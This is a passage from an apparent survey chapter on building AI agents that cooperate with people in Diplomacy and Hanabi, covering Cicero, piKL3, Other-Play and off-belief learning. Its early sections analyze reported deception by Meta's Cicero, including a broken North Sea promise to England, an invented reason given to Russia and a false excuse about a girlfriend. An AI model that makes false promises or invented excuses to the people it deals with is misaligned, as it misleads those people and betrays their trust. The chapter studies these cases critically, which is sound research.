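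Talk is more closely linked to success among human players. Li and colleagues compared the winners of human games on webDiplomacy with randomly chosen losers. Winners used more negotiation tactics than losers with the same number of supply centers, so being ahead does not fully explain the difference. However, models that used a player's tactics to predict whether they would gain centers were right only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

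### The dispute over honesty

In the Cicero paper, Bakhtin and colleagues describe the agent as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a member of the team, wrote publicly that Cicero would never intentionally backstab, though it sometimes changed its mind. Andrew Goff, a champion player who also worked on Cicero, told Vice (*Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*) that it played better when it didn't lie, even when that meant telling a player it was about to attack them. The paper does not report an experiment with people that compares an honest Cicero with a lying one, so Goff's claim remains an expert's impression.

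Peter Park and colleagues, who went through the transcripts of Cicero's games for *AI Deception*, came to the opposite view. They call Cicero "an expert liar" and accuse it of premeditated deception. Their main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France, and people played England and Germany:

1. Cicero asked Germany which of them should move into the North Sea, and the two agreed on an invasion.
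2. Cicero promised England its support if anyone invaded the North Sea.
3. Cicero told Germany to go ahead, and mentioned that England believed it had French support.

Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero made the promise to England only after planning the attack with Germany. Cicero won the game with more than twice as many centers as the runner-up. Later surveys such as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) repeat the example as an established case of AI deception.

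### False when sent, or broken later

A promise can mislead because the sender already plans to break it, or because the sender means it but later changes plans without telling anyone. Cicero's design readily produces the second case, because it replans after every message and never has to announce a change.

The design also allows statements that are false when Cicero sends them. The dialogue model sometimes contradicts Cicero's plan despite the filters, and promises about later turns aren't based on planning. An intent is only a list of orders, so it can't express a condition like "if anyone invades". Claims about anything other than moves don't depend on the intent.

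Cicero has no step that searches for a useful lie. Its planner never considers telling England one thing while doing another. The closest thing is a filter that estimates how much a message will hurt Cicero's position. If the dialogue model happens to write a false reassurance and the other checks miss it, this filter may keep it and drop a more revealing message. But the filter seldom applies, and it doesn't search for the most useful message.

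This leaves more explanations for the North Sea exchange than Park and colleagues allow. Because Cicero replans so often, it may have dropped the attack while talking with England and returned to it a moment later. It may have written a promise that contradicted its plan. Or the promise may have had little connection to any plan, because it depended on an invasion. We could distinguish these explanations using the plan Cicero held when it wrote to England, but not using the order of the messages, and *AI Deception* bases its case on the messages.

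None of these explanations helps England. By the third message, Cicero was planning with Germany again, and its text described England's mistaken belief without correcting it. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concedes that Cicero could technically have changed its plan between all these messages, but calls this an absurd way to think about deception. The essay argues that what matters is whether Cicero's messages and moves together look deceptive and harm another player.

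This is close to the definition in *AI Deception*, under which a system deceives if it regularly produces false beliefs in others in pursuit of something other than the truth. The definition does not require the system to have beliefs or goals. By that standard, the exchange is a fair example of deceptive behavior, though Cicero's design makes it unlikely that the program planned the lie as part of the attack.

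Park and colleagues also argue that an honest commitment must be sincere when a player makes it, and that the player must then keep it. The LessWrong essay objects that this would count every change of plan as deception, even if the player gives fair warning. The objection is reasonable, but the essay adds that Cicero never gave such warnings.

### Two more examples

*AI Deception* also describes a game in which Cicero, as Austria, attacked Russia despite an agreement not to. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero answered that it had expected Russia to take some easy gains in Turkey and then attack Austria. The agreement may have matched Cicero's plan at the time. The explanation is more doubtful, because the planner gives the dialogue model orders without the reasons for them. The dialogue model had to generate a plausible reason, which may have had nothing to do with why the planner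 chose the attack.

During one game, Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, Cicero wrote, "I am on the phone with my gf." This is its clearest falsehood, because a change of plan could not explain it. Emily Dinan, one of Cicero's developers, reported the message in 2022. Park and colleagues suggest that it may have increased the player's trust in Cicero as a supposed human. But the planner did not choose the excuse. People in the training games presumably explained their absences in this way, and imitating them would be enough to produce the message. It is therefore good evidence that Cicero could make false statements, but does little to show that it used them strategically.

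### What the team replied

Cicero's developers had addressed the question before *AI Deception* appeared. In the December 2022 Reddit session, one of them, posting as MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero may change its mind and not follow through on what it has discussed, but that it "does not intentionally lie". Goff added that Cicero had only ever lied by accident, and that the team could see that it meant its messages when it sent them. This claim is about Cicero's logged plans, so outsiders who read only the messages can't check it.

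Meta did not contest Park and colleagues' findings when Agence France-Presse asked about them in 2024. The company called Cicero "purely a research project" and said that the models had been trained only to play Diplomacy and that it had no plans to use them in products (Taipei Times, 2024). In its statement, Meta did not defend the claim of honesty or explain the North Sea exchange.

### How often it happened

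A handful of examples from 40 games can't show how often Cicero misled people, but the 2024 games give a better idea. Wongkamjan and colleagues count a promise as broken even when the player changed plans without saying so, which is close to Park and colleagues' stricter standard. Even so, their program flagged only 53 of 6,960 messages from Cicero to people, and about half of its flags are wrong.

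The true number of misleading messages is probably higher, because the program checks only specific moves. It missed a case in which a human playing Italy accepted an alliance with Cicero and then betrayed Cicero, because accepting an alliance doesn't mention a specific move. It would also miss the same behavior by Cicero, lies about other players, and invented excuses.

Players were poor judges of which messages were lies. They marked 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero as lies, about twice the rate for messages from other people (7.1%), but they recognized only five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling each other. In a sample from four games, players marked 289 of the messages they received as lies, and experts agreed with them on only five.

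Even when senders label their own messages, it can be unclear which ones were lies. In one game, Germany asked a human playing France to leave Burgundy empty. The player agreed, labeled the answer as true, and then moved into Burgundy. The player may have changed plans after answering. Cicero's developers offered the same defense for their agent.

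## Regularizing toward people at three stages in Hanabi

Diplomacy players all see the same board, but Hanabi players can't see their own cards. Before a Hanabi agent can simulate a move, it needs a *belief*, meaning a probability for each hand it might be holding. The belief comes partly from the hints and visible cards, and partly from the moves of the partner, who can see the agent's hand and plays accordingly. The agent can learn from those moves only if it has a model of how its partner plays.

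### Inferring a hand from a partner's choices

When the partner takes an action *a*, the agent updates its belief about each possible hand *h*:

$$B_{\text{new}}(h) \;\propto\; B_{\text{old}}(h)\;\pi_{\text{partner}}(a \mid h)$$

A hand becomes more likely if a partner who saw it would often have taken that action.

In the earlier example, your partner points to a single red card, which has a 30% chance of being playable based on the literal hint alone. Suppose your partner gives this hint 60% of the time when the card is playable and 5% of the time when it isn't. The weights are then 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for playable and 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 for unplayable, so the chance that the card is playable rises to 84%. If your partner hints at colors regardless of what is playable, the chance stays at 30%. An agent with the wrong model of its partner therefore misjudges its own hand as well as the partner's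 next move.

### SPARTA

Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, used such beliefs in a search method called SPARTA. It starts from a *blueprint*, a policy that both players know and have agreed on. In the basic version, one player searches and the other simply follows the blueprint. The searching player does the following:

1. It lists every hand that fits the hints and the visible cards. There can be almost 10 million.
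2. Each time the partner moves, it deletes the hands for which the blueprint would have chosen a different move.
3. On its own turn, it draws hands from the remaining list for each legal action and plays out the game, with both players following the blueprint after that action.
4. It takes the action with the best average score if that beats the blueprint's own choice by more than 0.05 points. Otherwise it follows the blueprint.

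Lerer and colleagues applied SPARTA to SAD, the self-play agent that did badly with unfamiliar partners in the cross-play tests. Two copies of SAD scored 24.08 without search and 24.53 when one of them searched, and the share of perfect games rose from 56.1% to 71.1%. The score rose to 24.61 when both searched, but this required each player to reproduce the other's search exactly, including its random numbers, which a human partner can't do.

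Lerer and colleagues also proved that the search can lower the expected score by at most

$$\frac{2\,T\,\Delta\,|A|}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where *T* is the length of the game, Δ the range of possible scores, |*A*| the number of actions and *N* the number of simulated games per move. The possible loss shrinks to zero as *N* grows, but the bound is extremely loose. For a game of 65 turns with 20 actions and 10,000 simulations per move, it allows a loss of 650 points in a game with a maximum of 25. The experiments are much better evidence that the search helps.

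### When the partner departs from the blueprint

The proof and the experiments both assume that the searching player knows the partner's policy exactly. Lerer and colleagues tested what happens otherwise by having two players search independently, each wrongly assuming that the other followed the blueprint. Sometimes a player ruled out every possible hand, because the partner had made a move that the blueprint would not have made with any of them. To keep the search running, the researchers had to add some uncertainty about the partner's policy. Even then, players who could leave the blueprint for any gain, however small, averaged about 14 points, compared with 22.99 for the same blueprint without search. Requiring a larger gain raised the score to 24.18 at best, just below the 24.21 scored with one searcher.

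People depart from any model far more often, and even the human clone matches only about 64% of their moves. Suppose an agent used this clone as its blueprint and deleted every hand for which the clone would have chosen a different move from the partner's. If the mismatches were independent, the agent's real hand would still be on the list after ten of the partner's moves only about 1% of the time. Jacob and colleagues point out that a single move the clone would never make can leave no hands, which ends the search.

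### Learned beliefs

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, replaced the list of hands with a neural network. The network takes everything the player has seen, *x*, and predicts the player's own cards one at a time, from the oldest to the newest:

$$P(c_1,\dots,c_5 \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{5} P(c_j \mid x, c_1,\dots,c_{j-1})$$

Each prediction takes the earlier ones into account, because if the oldest card is the red 5, no other card in the hand can be the red 5. The network learns from simulated games, where the program knows the real hands. During play, the agent samples hands from the network and throws out those that contradict the hints or the visible cards. If too few remain, the agent follows the blueprint for that move.

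The researchers reduced the computation needed for search. With exact beliefs, having one player search raised a self-play blueprint's score from 24.08 to 24.52 and took 215 seconds per game. With learned beliefs, the score was 24.48 and a game took 47 seconds, partly because that version simulated only 16 moves ahead and estimated the rest of the score. In a variant with seven cards per hand, the exact method ran out of memory, but the learned one still worked.

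With human partners, the more important advantage of learned beliefs is that an unexpected move makes the network's predictions less accurate but doesn't empty the list of possible hands. The network can still go wrong in unfamiliar situations, because it learned from games in which both players followed the blueprint. In *Learned Belief Search*, simulating games to the end worked slightly worse than stopping after 16 moves. The researchers suspect that full simulations favored moves leading to situations that were rare in the network's training.

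### Adding the human anchor

Jacob and colleagues combined learned beliefs with the piKL formula, using the human clone as both blueprint and anchor. At λ = 2, a one-point advantage multiplies an action's odds by 1.6, and a ten-point advantage by about 150.

The table shows how well the search predicted human moves, and the average score when both players searched independently and took their top-rated action.

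| Anchor strength λ | Human moves predicted | Score with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no anchor) | 25.3% | 19.98 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.72 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 23.39 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 22.93 |
| 10 | About the same as the clone | 21.98 |
| Clone without search | 63.6% | 19.72 |

At λ = 10, the search scored more than two points higher than the clone and predicted human moves equally well. Jacob and colleagues found that most of the gain came from avoiding blunders, especially those that lost the team its last life, and that the agents kept using human-like signals.

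The anchor also helped when both players searched independently, each wrongly assuming that the other followed the clone. Without the anchor, the team scored lower when both players searched (19.98) than when only one did (22.78). At λ = 0.5, the team scored higher with two searchers (23.72) than with one (23.07). The anchor kept both players close enough to the clone that their wrong assumption did little harm.

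### Modeling players of different skill

piKL3, the Hanabi agent by Hu and colleagues, uses regularization in three separate steps. The first produces a better model of human players than the clone.

The researchers generated 250,000 games in which both players used regularized search around the clone. For each game, each player drew its own λ from one of four bell-shaped distributions, centered on 1, 2, 5 and 10. A player with λ near 10 changes the clone's choice only to avoid a serious mistake, while a player with λ near 1 also corrects smaller ones. With 10,000 simulations per move, a game took about five minutes on one graphics processor, and the whole set took 42 hours on 500 processors.

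Hu and colleagues then trained a new network to imitate these games. Its input includes the center of the distribution the player's λ was drawn from, so one network can play at four levels. They could have repeated the procedure, using the new network to simulate the games, but found that one round was enough.

| λ level of the player model | Score with a copy | Score with the regularized best response |
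|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.81 | 22.99 |
| 5 | 22.06 | 23.10 |
| 2 | 22.36 | 23.20 |
| 1 | 22.66 | 23.34 |

Hu and colleagues averaged each of these scores over 5,000 games, and all are well above the clone's 19.72. The four levels differ by less than a point, and even the weakest is about six points above the average human team in the training data. The model therefore covers a range of good players, but probably not beginners. Changing λ affects how well a simulated player calculates more than how it reads hints, and beginners and experts differ in both.

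### A best response with a penalty

In the second step, the researchers trained a best response to this player model, which played each game at one of its four levels, chosen at random. Since the model plays better than the clone, the best response can learn to work with competent players.

They used Q-learning, a standard method that trains a network to estimate the points still to come, *Q(x, a)*, if a player in situation *x* takes action *a*. After each move, the method adjusts the estimate toward the points just scored plus the estimated value of the best next action. Hu and colleagues changed how it picks that next action:

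$$Q(x_t, a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma\, Q(x_{t+1}, a')$$

$$a' = \arg\max_a \big[\,Q(x_{t+1}, a) + \lambda \log \tau(a \mid x_{t+1})\,\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the number of points scored at this step, γ discounts later points, and τ is the original human clone. With λ = 0, this is ordinary Q-learning. The agent also uses the sum in the brackets to choose its moves, both in training, where it sometimes tries random moves, and afterward.

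The penalty affects which action the agent expects to take next, but the update doesn't subtract it from the score. *Q* therefore remains an estimate of points, and small penalties don't add up over a long game.

Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.1, much lower than in the player model, because this policy only needs to stay understandable, not to predict people. In the earlier example of an agent exploiting its partner by repeating an old hint, suppose people repeat a hint one time in a thousand and give an ordinary hint half the time. The repeated hint then has to be worth at least 0.62 points more than the ordinary one. This rules out tricks with small gains, but the agent would still use a trick worth a whole point. The rest of the protection has to come from the stronger player model, which has fewer weaknesses to exploit.

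When paired with the player model, the best response scored 0.7 to 1.2 points more than the player model did with a copy of itself. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the best response having a weaker penalty and being able to learn to plan over several moves, while the search behind the player model improved only one move at a time.

### Search during play

In games with real people, the best response encounters situations unlike those in its training games and may choose very bad moves. The third step therefore adds search during play. On each turn, piKL3 samples hands from a learned belief model, runs 5,000 simulated games and applies the piKL formula with λ = 2.

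Here the anchor is the best response from the second step, not the human clone. Suppose the best response prefers one move to another by 19 to 1. At λ = 2, the search picks the other move only if it is worth at least 5.9 points more. That would be the case if the preferred move lost the last life, and with it 15 points, but not if the difference were one or two points. Hu and colleagues chose a high λ because severe mistakes usually show up within a few simulated moves, while small differences between estimates are less reliable.

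In the simulations, the partner follows a version of the player model without the skill input, because the agent doesn't know how strong a new partner is. A partner who reads hints very differently can still make both the simulations and the belief inaccurate.

### One game with a stranger

Bard and colleagues had proposed play with unknown partners as a challenge for Hanabi agents, separate from self-play. Hu and colleagues first tested piKL3 with 56 people recruited through Reddit, the BoardGameArena forum, social media advertising and two Discord channels for Hanabi fans. Each person played three games in random order: one with piKL3, one with the plain best response to the clone, and one with a human expert who had played Hanabi for more than 500 hours.

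The players could not chat, and random usernames hid who was human. Both agents also waited longer before less obvious moves, so their speed wouldn't reveal that they were agents.

| Participants' own skill rating | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomer (2) | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
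| Beginner (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Expert (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

The experts' low average with strangers is the most surprising result. Many of their games probably ended at zero because the team lost all three lives. If surviving teams averaged about 22 points, teams with an expert lost all their lives in about a third of games, and teams with piKL3 in a little over a fifth. An expert may give a hint that only makes sense to someone who knows particular conventions, and a beginner may then play the wrong card. Hu and colleagues add that advanced players mostly play with people they know, so that they can discuss strategy after each game, and that few favor the standard two-player version.

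Experts scored 23.14 points with other experts, 3.9 more than with piKL3 and 6.2 more than with the plain best response. Hu and colleagues explain that the expert community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions, which its members recognize quickly.

The paper's abstract says that piKL3 outperforms human experts as a partner for a diverse group. piKL3's average score is 2.6 points higher, but that lead is only about 1.4 standard errors if the two sets of games are independent. Since the same 56 people played in both, a paired comparison might be more precise, but the paper doesn't report one. With expert partners, human experts lead the plain best response by 2.5 standard errors and piKL3 by 1.7.

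The test doesn't show which agent is better, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. piKL3 averaged 0.45 points more than the plain best response, which did slightly better with beginners and intermediate players. piKL3's lead came from the experts and the two newcomers. The newcomers' two games with piKL3 must have ended with 20 points and zero, so a single game accounts for most of that lead.

### Repeated games with experts

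Hu and colleagues expected piKL3's advantages to be clearest with strong partners, so they invited experts to play up to 20 games each, alternating between the two agents. The experts knew which agent they were playing with and earned $0.60 for every point.

| | Plain best response | piKL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 111 | 113 |
| Average score | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.23 ± 0.52 |
| Perfect games | 22.5% ± 4.0 | 31.9% ± 4.4 |

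piKL3 led on both measures, with p-values of 0.097 for the score and 0.058 for perfect games. Neither reaches the usual threshold of 0.05, and Hu and colleagues call the results strongly suggestive. The p-values also match one-sided tests, which only ask whether piKL3 is better. Two-sided tests on the same numbers would give about 0.19 and 0.11. In absolute terms, the experts had 25 perfect games with the plain best response and 36 with piKL3.

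A one-point gain at this level is substantial because, according to Hu and colleagues, training a policy from 20 points to 21 takes about as much time and data as reaching 20 from scratch.

Both agents scored much higher in the repeated games than in the single games with experts, where piKL3 scored 19.29 and the plain best response 16.93. The two groups of experts may have differed, but the experts in the repeated games could also learn each agent's habits. If they did, this probably helped the plain best response more, since it gained 4.3 points and piKL3 gained 2.9. The advantage of human-like play may be largest in the first game with a new partner, but the test of such games was too small to measure it.

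### Which step helps

piKL3 differs from the plain best response in its player model, its penalty during training and its search during play. Hu and colleagues could not afford enough games with people to test these separately, so the experiments can't show which of them produced the improvement. Adding search to the plain best response might have been enough.

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) tested a related component without human players. They trained a clone on games from hanab.live, then improved it through self-play with a penalty for moving away from the clone. The penalty's weight ranged from 0 to 0.7, on a different scale from piKL3's λ. All the resulting agents scored higher in self-play than the clone did. But the agents with weights of 0 and 0.01, which had started from the clone's network, scored worse when paired with the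 clone than two copies of the clone scored together. The agent without a penalty predicted 32.7% of human moves, compared with 67.4% for the clone. An agent with a weight of 0.13 predicted 60.5% and had the best self-play score (23.42).

This is good evidence that self-play needs an anchor to preserve human conventions. It is weaker evidence that piKL3's second step needs one, because there the agent trains with a fixed human-like partner and so has less freedom to invent conventions. The same study also trained a best response without any penalty, using a partner cloned from the full set of 101,096 two-player games. It averaged 22.59 with the human proxies, close to the 22.76 they averaged with one another. The proxies were regularized agents built from clones of the same games, so they may have shared some of the training partner's quirks.

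The amount of data mattered a great deal. When the researchers used only a small public set of games, the best response scored 19.41 with the proxies, and the clone scored 2.12. piKL3 learned from 235,000 human games, and Hu and colleagues name its need for such a large dataset as its main limitation.

All of those games came from BoardGameArena, where experts seldom play, which may explain why piKL3 was a worse partner for experts than other human experts were. An agent trained on games from hanab.live, where players follow a published set of conventions, might play better with experts and worse with beginners. Dizdarević and colleagues had the data for such an agent, but they tested theirs only with proxies and left games with people to future work.

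## Agents built without an explicit human model

Few tasks have as many records of human play as piKL3 needed, and some researchers think an agent can be a good partner without them. They argue that self-play fails with strangers because each training run invents its own arbitrary signals. An agent that never invented such signals would act on the rules of the game alone, so a sensible partner could follow it without having met it before. Researchers call this goal *zero-shot coordination*. Hengyuan Hu, the first author of the piKL3 paper, also led the work on Other-Play and off-belief learning, two of the best-known methods for achieving it.

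### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues begin the Other-Play paper with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the 1-point levers, but which one varies between runs, so agents from separate runs match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would score 0.9 every time if both chose the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out.

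Other-Play finds this lever by training the agent with scrambled copies of itself:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[\, J(\pi, \phi(\pi))\, \big]$$

Here *J* is the team's expected score, and Φ is the set of relabelings that leave the game unchanged. The partner φ(π) follows the same policy with the labels shuffled. In Hanabi, the relabelings are the 120 ways of renaming the five colors. If the agent starts using a red hint to mean "discard your first card", its partner sees the hint in a random color, so the two copies can't use the color as a code.

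Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too. The method therefore assumes a partner who faces the same problem without shared labels. People do share labels, but Other-Play can't use them, so it would never learn conventions such as which side of the road people drive on.

Some arbitrary conventions also still work after the colors are relabeled. For example, a hint of "4" can mean "play your newest card" whatever the colors are called. In Diplomacy the method would have almost nothing to relabel, because no two powers or regions on the map are interchangeable.

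In the early test with board game club members, Other-Play did much better than self-play, but its teams still often lost all three lives. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu et al., 2021) compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. Participants played with both without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure, including trust, teamwork and how well they understood its play. They generally viewed the learned agent negatively.

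### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning (OBL) tries to exclude all conventions at first, then lets a few back in a fixed order. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game, now known as Cat & Dog, to illustrate the problem with conventions. Alice sees a cat or a dog, which a wall hides from Bob. She can end the game for 1 point, give up 5 points to remove the wall, or switch a light on or leave it off without losing points. Bob then either guesses the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or ends the game for half a point.

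Self-play agents learn a code in which Alice uses a light to tell Bob whether the animal is a cat or a dog, and they score 10. But "on means cat" and "on means dog" work equally well, and two agents with opposite codes lose 10 points every time. Without an agreement, Alice should remove the wall so Bob can see the animal, which earns 5 points with any Bob who can tell a cat from a dog.

An OBL agent learns a policy π₁ under two assumptions. It reads every past move as if a fixed policy π₀ had made it, and it expects all future moves to come from π₁. The value of an action *a* for a player who has seen *x* is

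$$Q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim B_{\pi_0}(x)}\big[\, r(s,a) + V^{\pi_1}(s')\, \big]$$

where $B_{\pi_0}(x)$ is the belief about the hidden state *s* if π₀ had played so far, *r* is the immediate score and *s′* is the state that follows. The agent then chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/*T*), the same formula as in a quantal response equilibrium, with a small temperature *T*.

At the first level, π₀ plays at random. Its moves don't depend on the cards it sees, so the only information in a hint is its literal content. In the earlier Hanabi example, the red card that your partner singled out would still have a 30% chance of being playable. In Cat & Dog, Bob learns nothing from the light and would end the game for half a point, so Alice removes the wall.

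This works because of the split between past and future. If Alice simply trained a best response to a random Bob, she would expect him to guess at random even after he saw the animal. Removing the wall would then lose her almost 5 points on average, so she would end the game for 1 point instead.

Hu and colleagues prove that OBL has exactly one solution for a given π₀ and temperature. The beliefs depend only on π₀, which does not change during training, so one can in principle work out the best actions backward from the last turn. Separate teams that start from the same π₀ should therefore end up with the same policy, apart from training errors.

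The second level uses the first-level policy as its π₀, and the third level uses the second-level policy. A first-level player gives useful facts, so a second-level player can take a hint to mean that the card matters. If a partner passes up a move that looks good, the second-level player infers that the partner can see a reason against it. In self-play, each level scores at least as well as the one before, apart from a possible loss of at most $t_{max}T/e$, where $t_{max}$ is the length of the game and $T$ is the temperature. For 65 turns and a temperature of 0.01, this bound is 0.24 points.

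In Hanabi, two first-level agents score 20.92 together, which shows how well players can do with literal information alone. That is about five points more than the average human team in piKL3's data. Hu and colleagues found that higher-level agents played better with a clone of human players than first-level agents did.

OBL assumes that a partner starts from literal facts and reasons in the same steps as the agent. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which people take only a few such steps, and fewer with inexperienced partners. The theory covers cooperative games in which players take turns, so it does not apply to Diplomacy, where players have conflicting interests and move at the same time.

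### Training with many kinds of partner

Another approach is to train an agent with partners that follow as many different conventions as possible. Fictitious co-play (FCP), introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse et al., 2021), first trains a pool of self-play agents from different random starts and keeps earlier copies of each to stand in for less skilled players. It then trains one agent as a best response to the whole pool. In Overcooked, the FCP agent scored higher with people than both a self-play agent and a best response to a human clone did, and people preferred it as a partner. This is the strongest result for the view that human data is unnecessary, although Overcooked clones are weak models of people.

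A pool of training partners helps only if its members differ in the right ways. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which four agents must spread out to four destinations, which they can divide in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own copies and 77 with agents from other runs. FCP, which trains an agent with a pool of partners, raised the score with agents from other runs only to 236.

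To create variety, Kang and colleagues pick a random game state, such as a cook standing in one part of the kitchen, and train partners that lose points for getting near it. These partners have to find another route or division of labor. The main agent trains half the time with them and half the time with a copy of itself. Blocking an essential state, such as the one where a cook picks up a plate, would only produce incompetent partners, so the program estimates how much each blocked state lowers the score and picks the more damaging ones less often as training goes on.

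In the four-destination game, the resulting agents scored 957 with agents from other runs. Kang and colleagues then had 40 people play one-minute games in the five standard Overcooked kitchens without knowing which method had produced their partner. The new agent scored highest in all five kitchens, collided with people less often, and got the best ratings for smooth teamwork. The researchers tuned the new method's settings separately for each environment. They compared it with FCP but not with a best response to a human clone, so the results show which way of creating variety works best but not whether human data would have helped more.

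These methods assume that the training partners cover the ways people behave. That may be realistic in Overcooked, where both cooks see the whole kitchen and differ mostly in their routes and roles. Hanabi has so many possible signaling systems that a pool of a few dozen agents can contain only a tiny sample of them.

### A common test with human proxies

These studies used different games and different stand-ins for people, so their scores are hard to compare. Dizdarević and colleagues set up the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge to test Hanabi agents with the same human proxies. They built four proxies, two each for the two-player and three-player games.

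The proxies are the regularized clones of hanab.live players mentioned earlier. That community's published strategies are called the H-group conventions. In self-play, the researchers trained each proxy by minimizing

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{self-play}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi)$$

where τ is the clone. The two policies are in the same order as in the driving agent's penalty.

The extra training helped mostly by keeping the agents from losing all three lives. The two-player clones did so in 11% and 18% of games with copies of themselves, and their proxies in at most 0.1%. The three-player clones, trained on fewer than half as many games, did so in 66% and 76% of games, and their proxies in less than 0.4%.

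The researchers checked in three ways whether the proxies still played like people. When they paired proxies with the original clones, the teams usually either did very well or lost everything, which suggests that the two shared conventions but the clones were brittle. The two-player proxies predicted 63% of human moves in unseen games, three and eight percentage points less than their clones. The proxies were also close to people on two simple measures of style. People gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they could, and the proxies did so on 45% and 48%. The proxies also knew about as much about a card as people did when they played it.

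These are good reasons to treat the proxies as human-like, but all three checks compare them with recorded games or with clones trained on those games. None tests how a proxy reacts to a partner who plays unlike anyone on hanab.live.

The researchers published only 1,858 two-player games and 1,221 three-player games, to encourage methods that need little human data. The public games come from successful teams, and the two-player games average 23.37 points, with none below 13. Entrants register in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games with the proxies. The researchers keep the proxies on their own server so that nobody can train against them.

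### What the scores say about human data

Dizdarević and colleagues entered several agents themselves. The table gives average scores with the proxies under strict scoring.

| Agent | Human games used in training | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBL, level 4 | None | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Best response to a clone | Public set | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| FCP | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
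| Self-play with a penalty for leaving the clone | Public set | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| Clone | Public set | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Best response to a clone | Full set | 22.59 | 18.80 |
| Proxies with each other | Full set | 22.76 | 20.86 |

In the two-player game, OBL outperformed every agent that learned from the public games, so someone with fewer than 2,000 human games would have done better to use OBL instead. The researchers conclude that current methods can't make good use of small human datasets.

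With the full dataset, which is 54 times as large, a best response scored 1.5 points more than OBL. Some of that lead may come from quirks that its training partner shared with the proxies. A large human dataset therefore still seems to help, but less than the failure of self-play might suggest.

The result supports OBL in particular, not methods without human data in general. Other-Play and FCP scored about seven points less than OBL. Other-Play's median was 19, far above its average of 13.91, so many of its games must have ended at zero. If the surviving teams averaged about 20 points, roughly three in ten lost all their lives. FCP did badly even though it trained with 144 partners, four versions from each of 36 self-play runs. The researchers trained it only once because of the cost, so a larger pool or another run might do better.

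OBL also works with the proxies, although it is not a very good model of them. In a second part of the challenge, agents predict the moves of human players. OBL's average loss was 1.33, or a typical probability of about 26% for the move the person made. On the same measure, the clone trained on the public games reached 42% and the proxies 58%. The clone therefore predicted human moves better than OBL but was a very poor partner. The gap between cooperation and prediction was wider for the best response to the clone, which scored 19.41 with the proxies but gave many human moves almost no probability.

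This suggests that a partner can work with people without acting like a person, as long as its hints make sense and it reads people's hints correctly. But the proxies can't get annoyed or say which partner they prefer, and in the study by Siu and colleagues, people preferred one of two partners with similar scores.

### Language models in Hanabi

General language models have no separate model of their partner, but they are trained on a great deal of human writing, including guides to games. Testing them can therefore show whether a designer needs an *explicit* human model, but not whether an agent needs human data.

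Dizdarević and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, play 100 games with the proxies. With a plain description of the game, it averaged 5.43 points in the two-player version. Adding a description of the H-group conventions raised the average to 9.91, but the median was still zero. In the three-player game, it scored 14.38 without the conventions and 14.62 with them, slightly more than any other agent without access to the full dataset. The three-player comparison did not include OBL, and 100 games leave a wide margin of error.

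Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models in teams of two to five copies. The best, including o3, Grok 3 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 15 to 18 points, while experienced people score roughly 18 to 23. Models without extended reasoning stayed below 10. These figures use partial scoring. DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.2 in the two-player game with a simple prompt, compared with 5.43 with the proxies. Partial scoring explains part of this difference, and playing with a copy of itself may explain more.

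Some of the models' weakness comes from difficulty tracking what each player can deduce about every card. When they had to do this themselves from turn to turn, without a program listing the deductions for them, o3 scored about 1.2 points lower and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7 points lower.

Ramesh and colleagues also tested teams that mixed two models of different strength. Teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3 points, and teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9. Replacing one o4-mini with a Grok 3 Mini raised the score by about 1.7 points. This is encouraging because mixed teams of self-play agents tend to score very poorly, but the test covered only one pair of models and ten games for each team size.

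### Two models, two "natural" conventions

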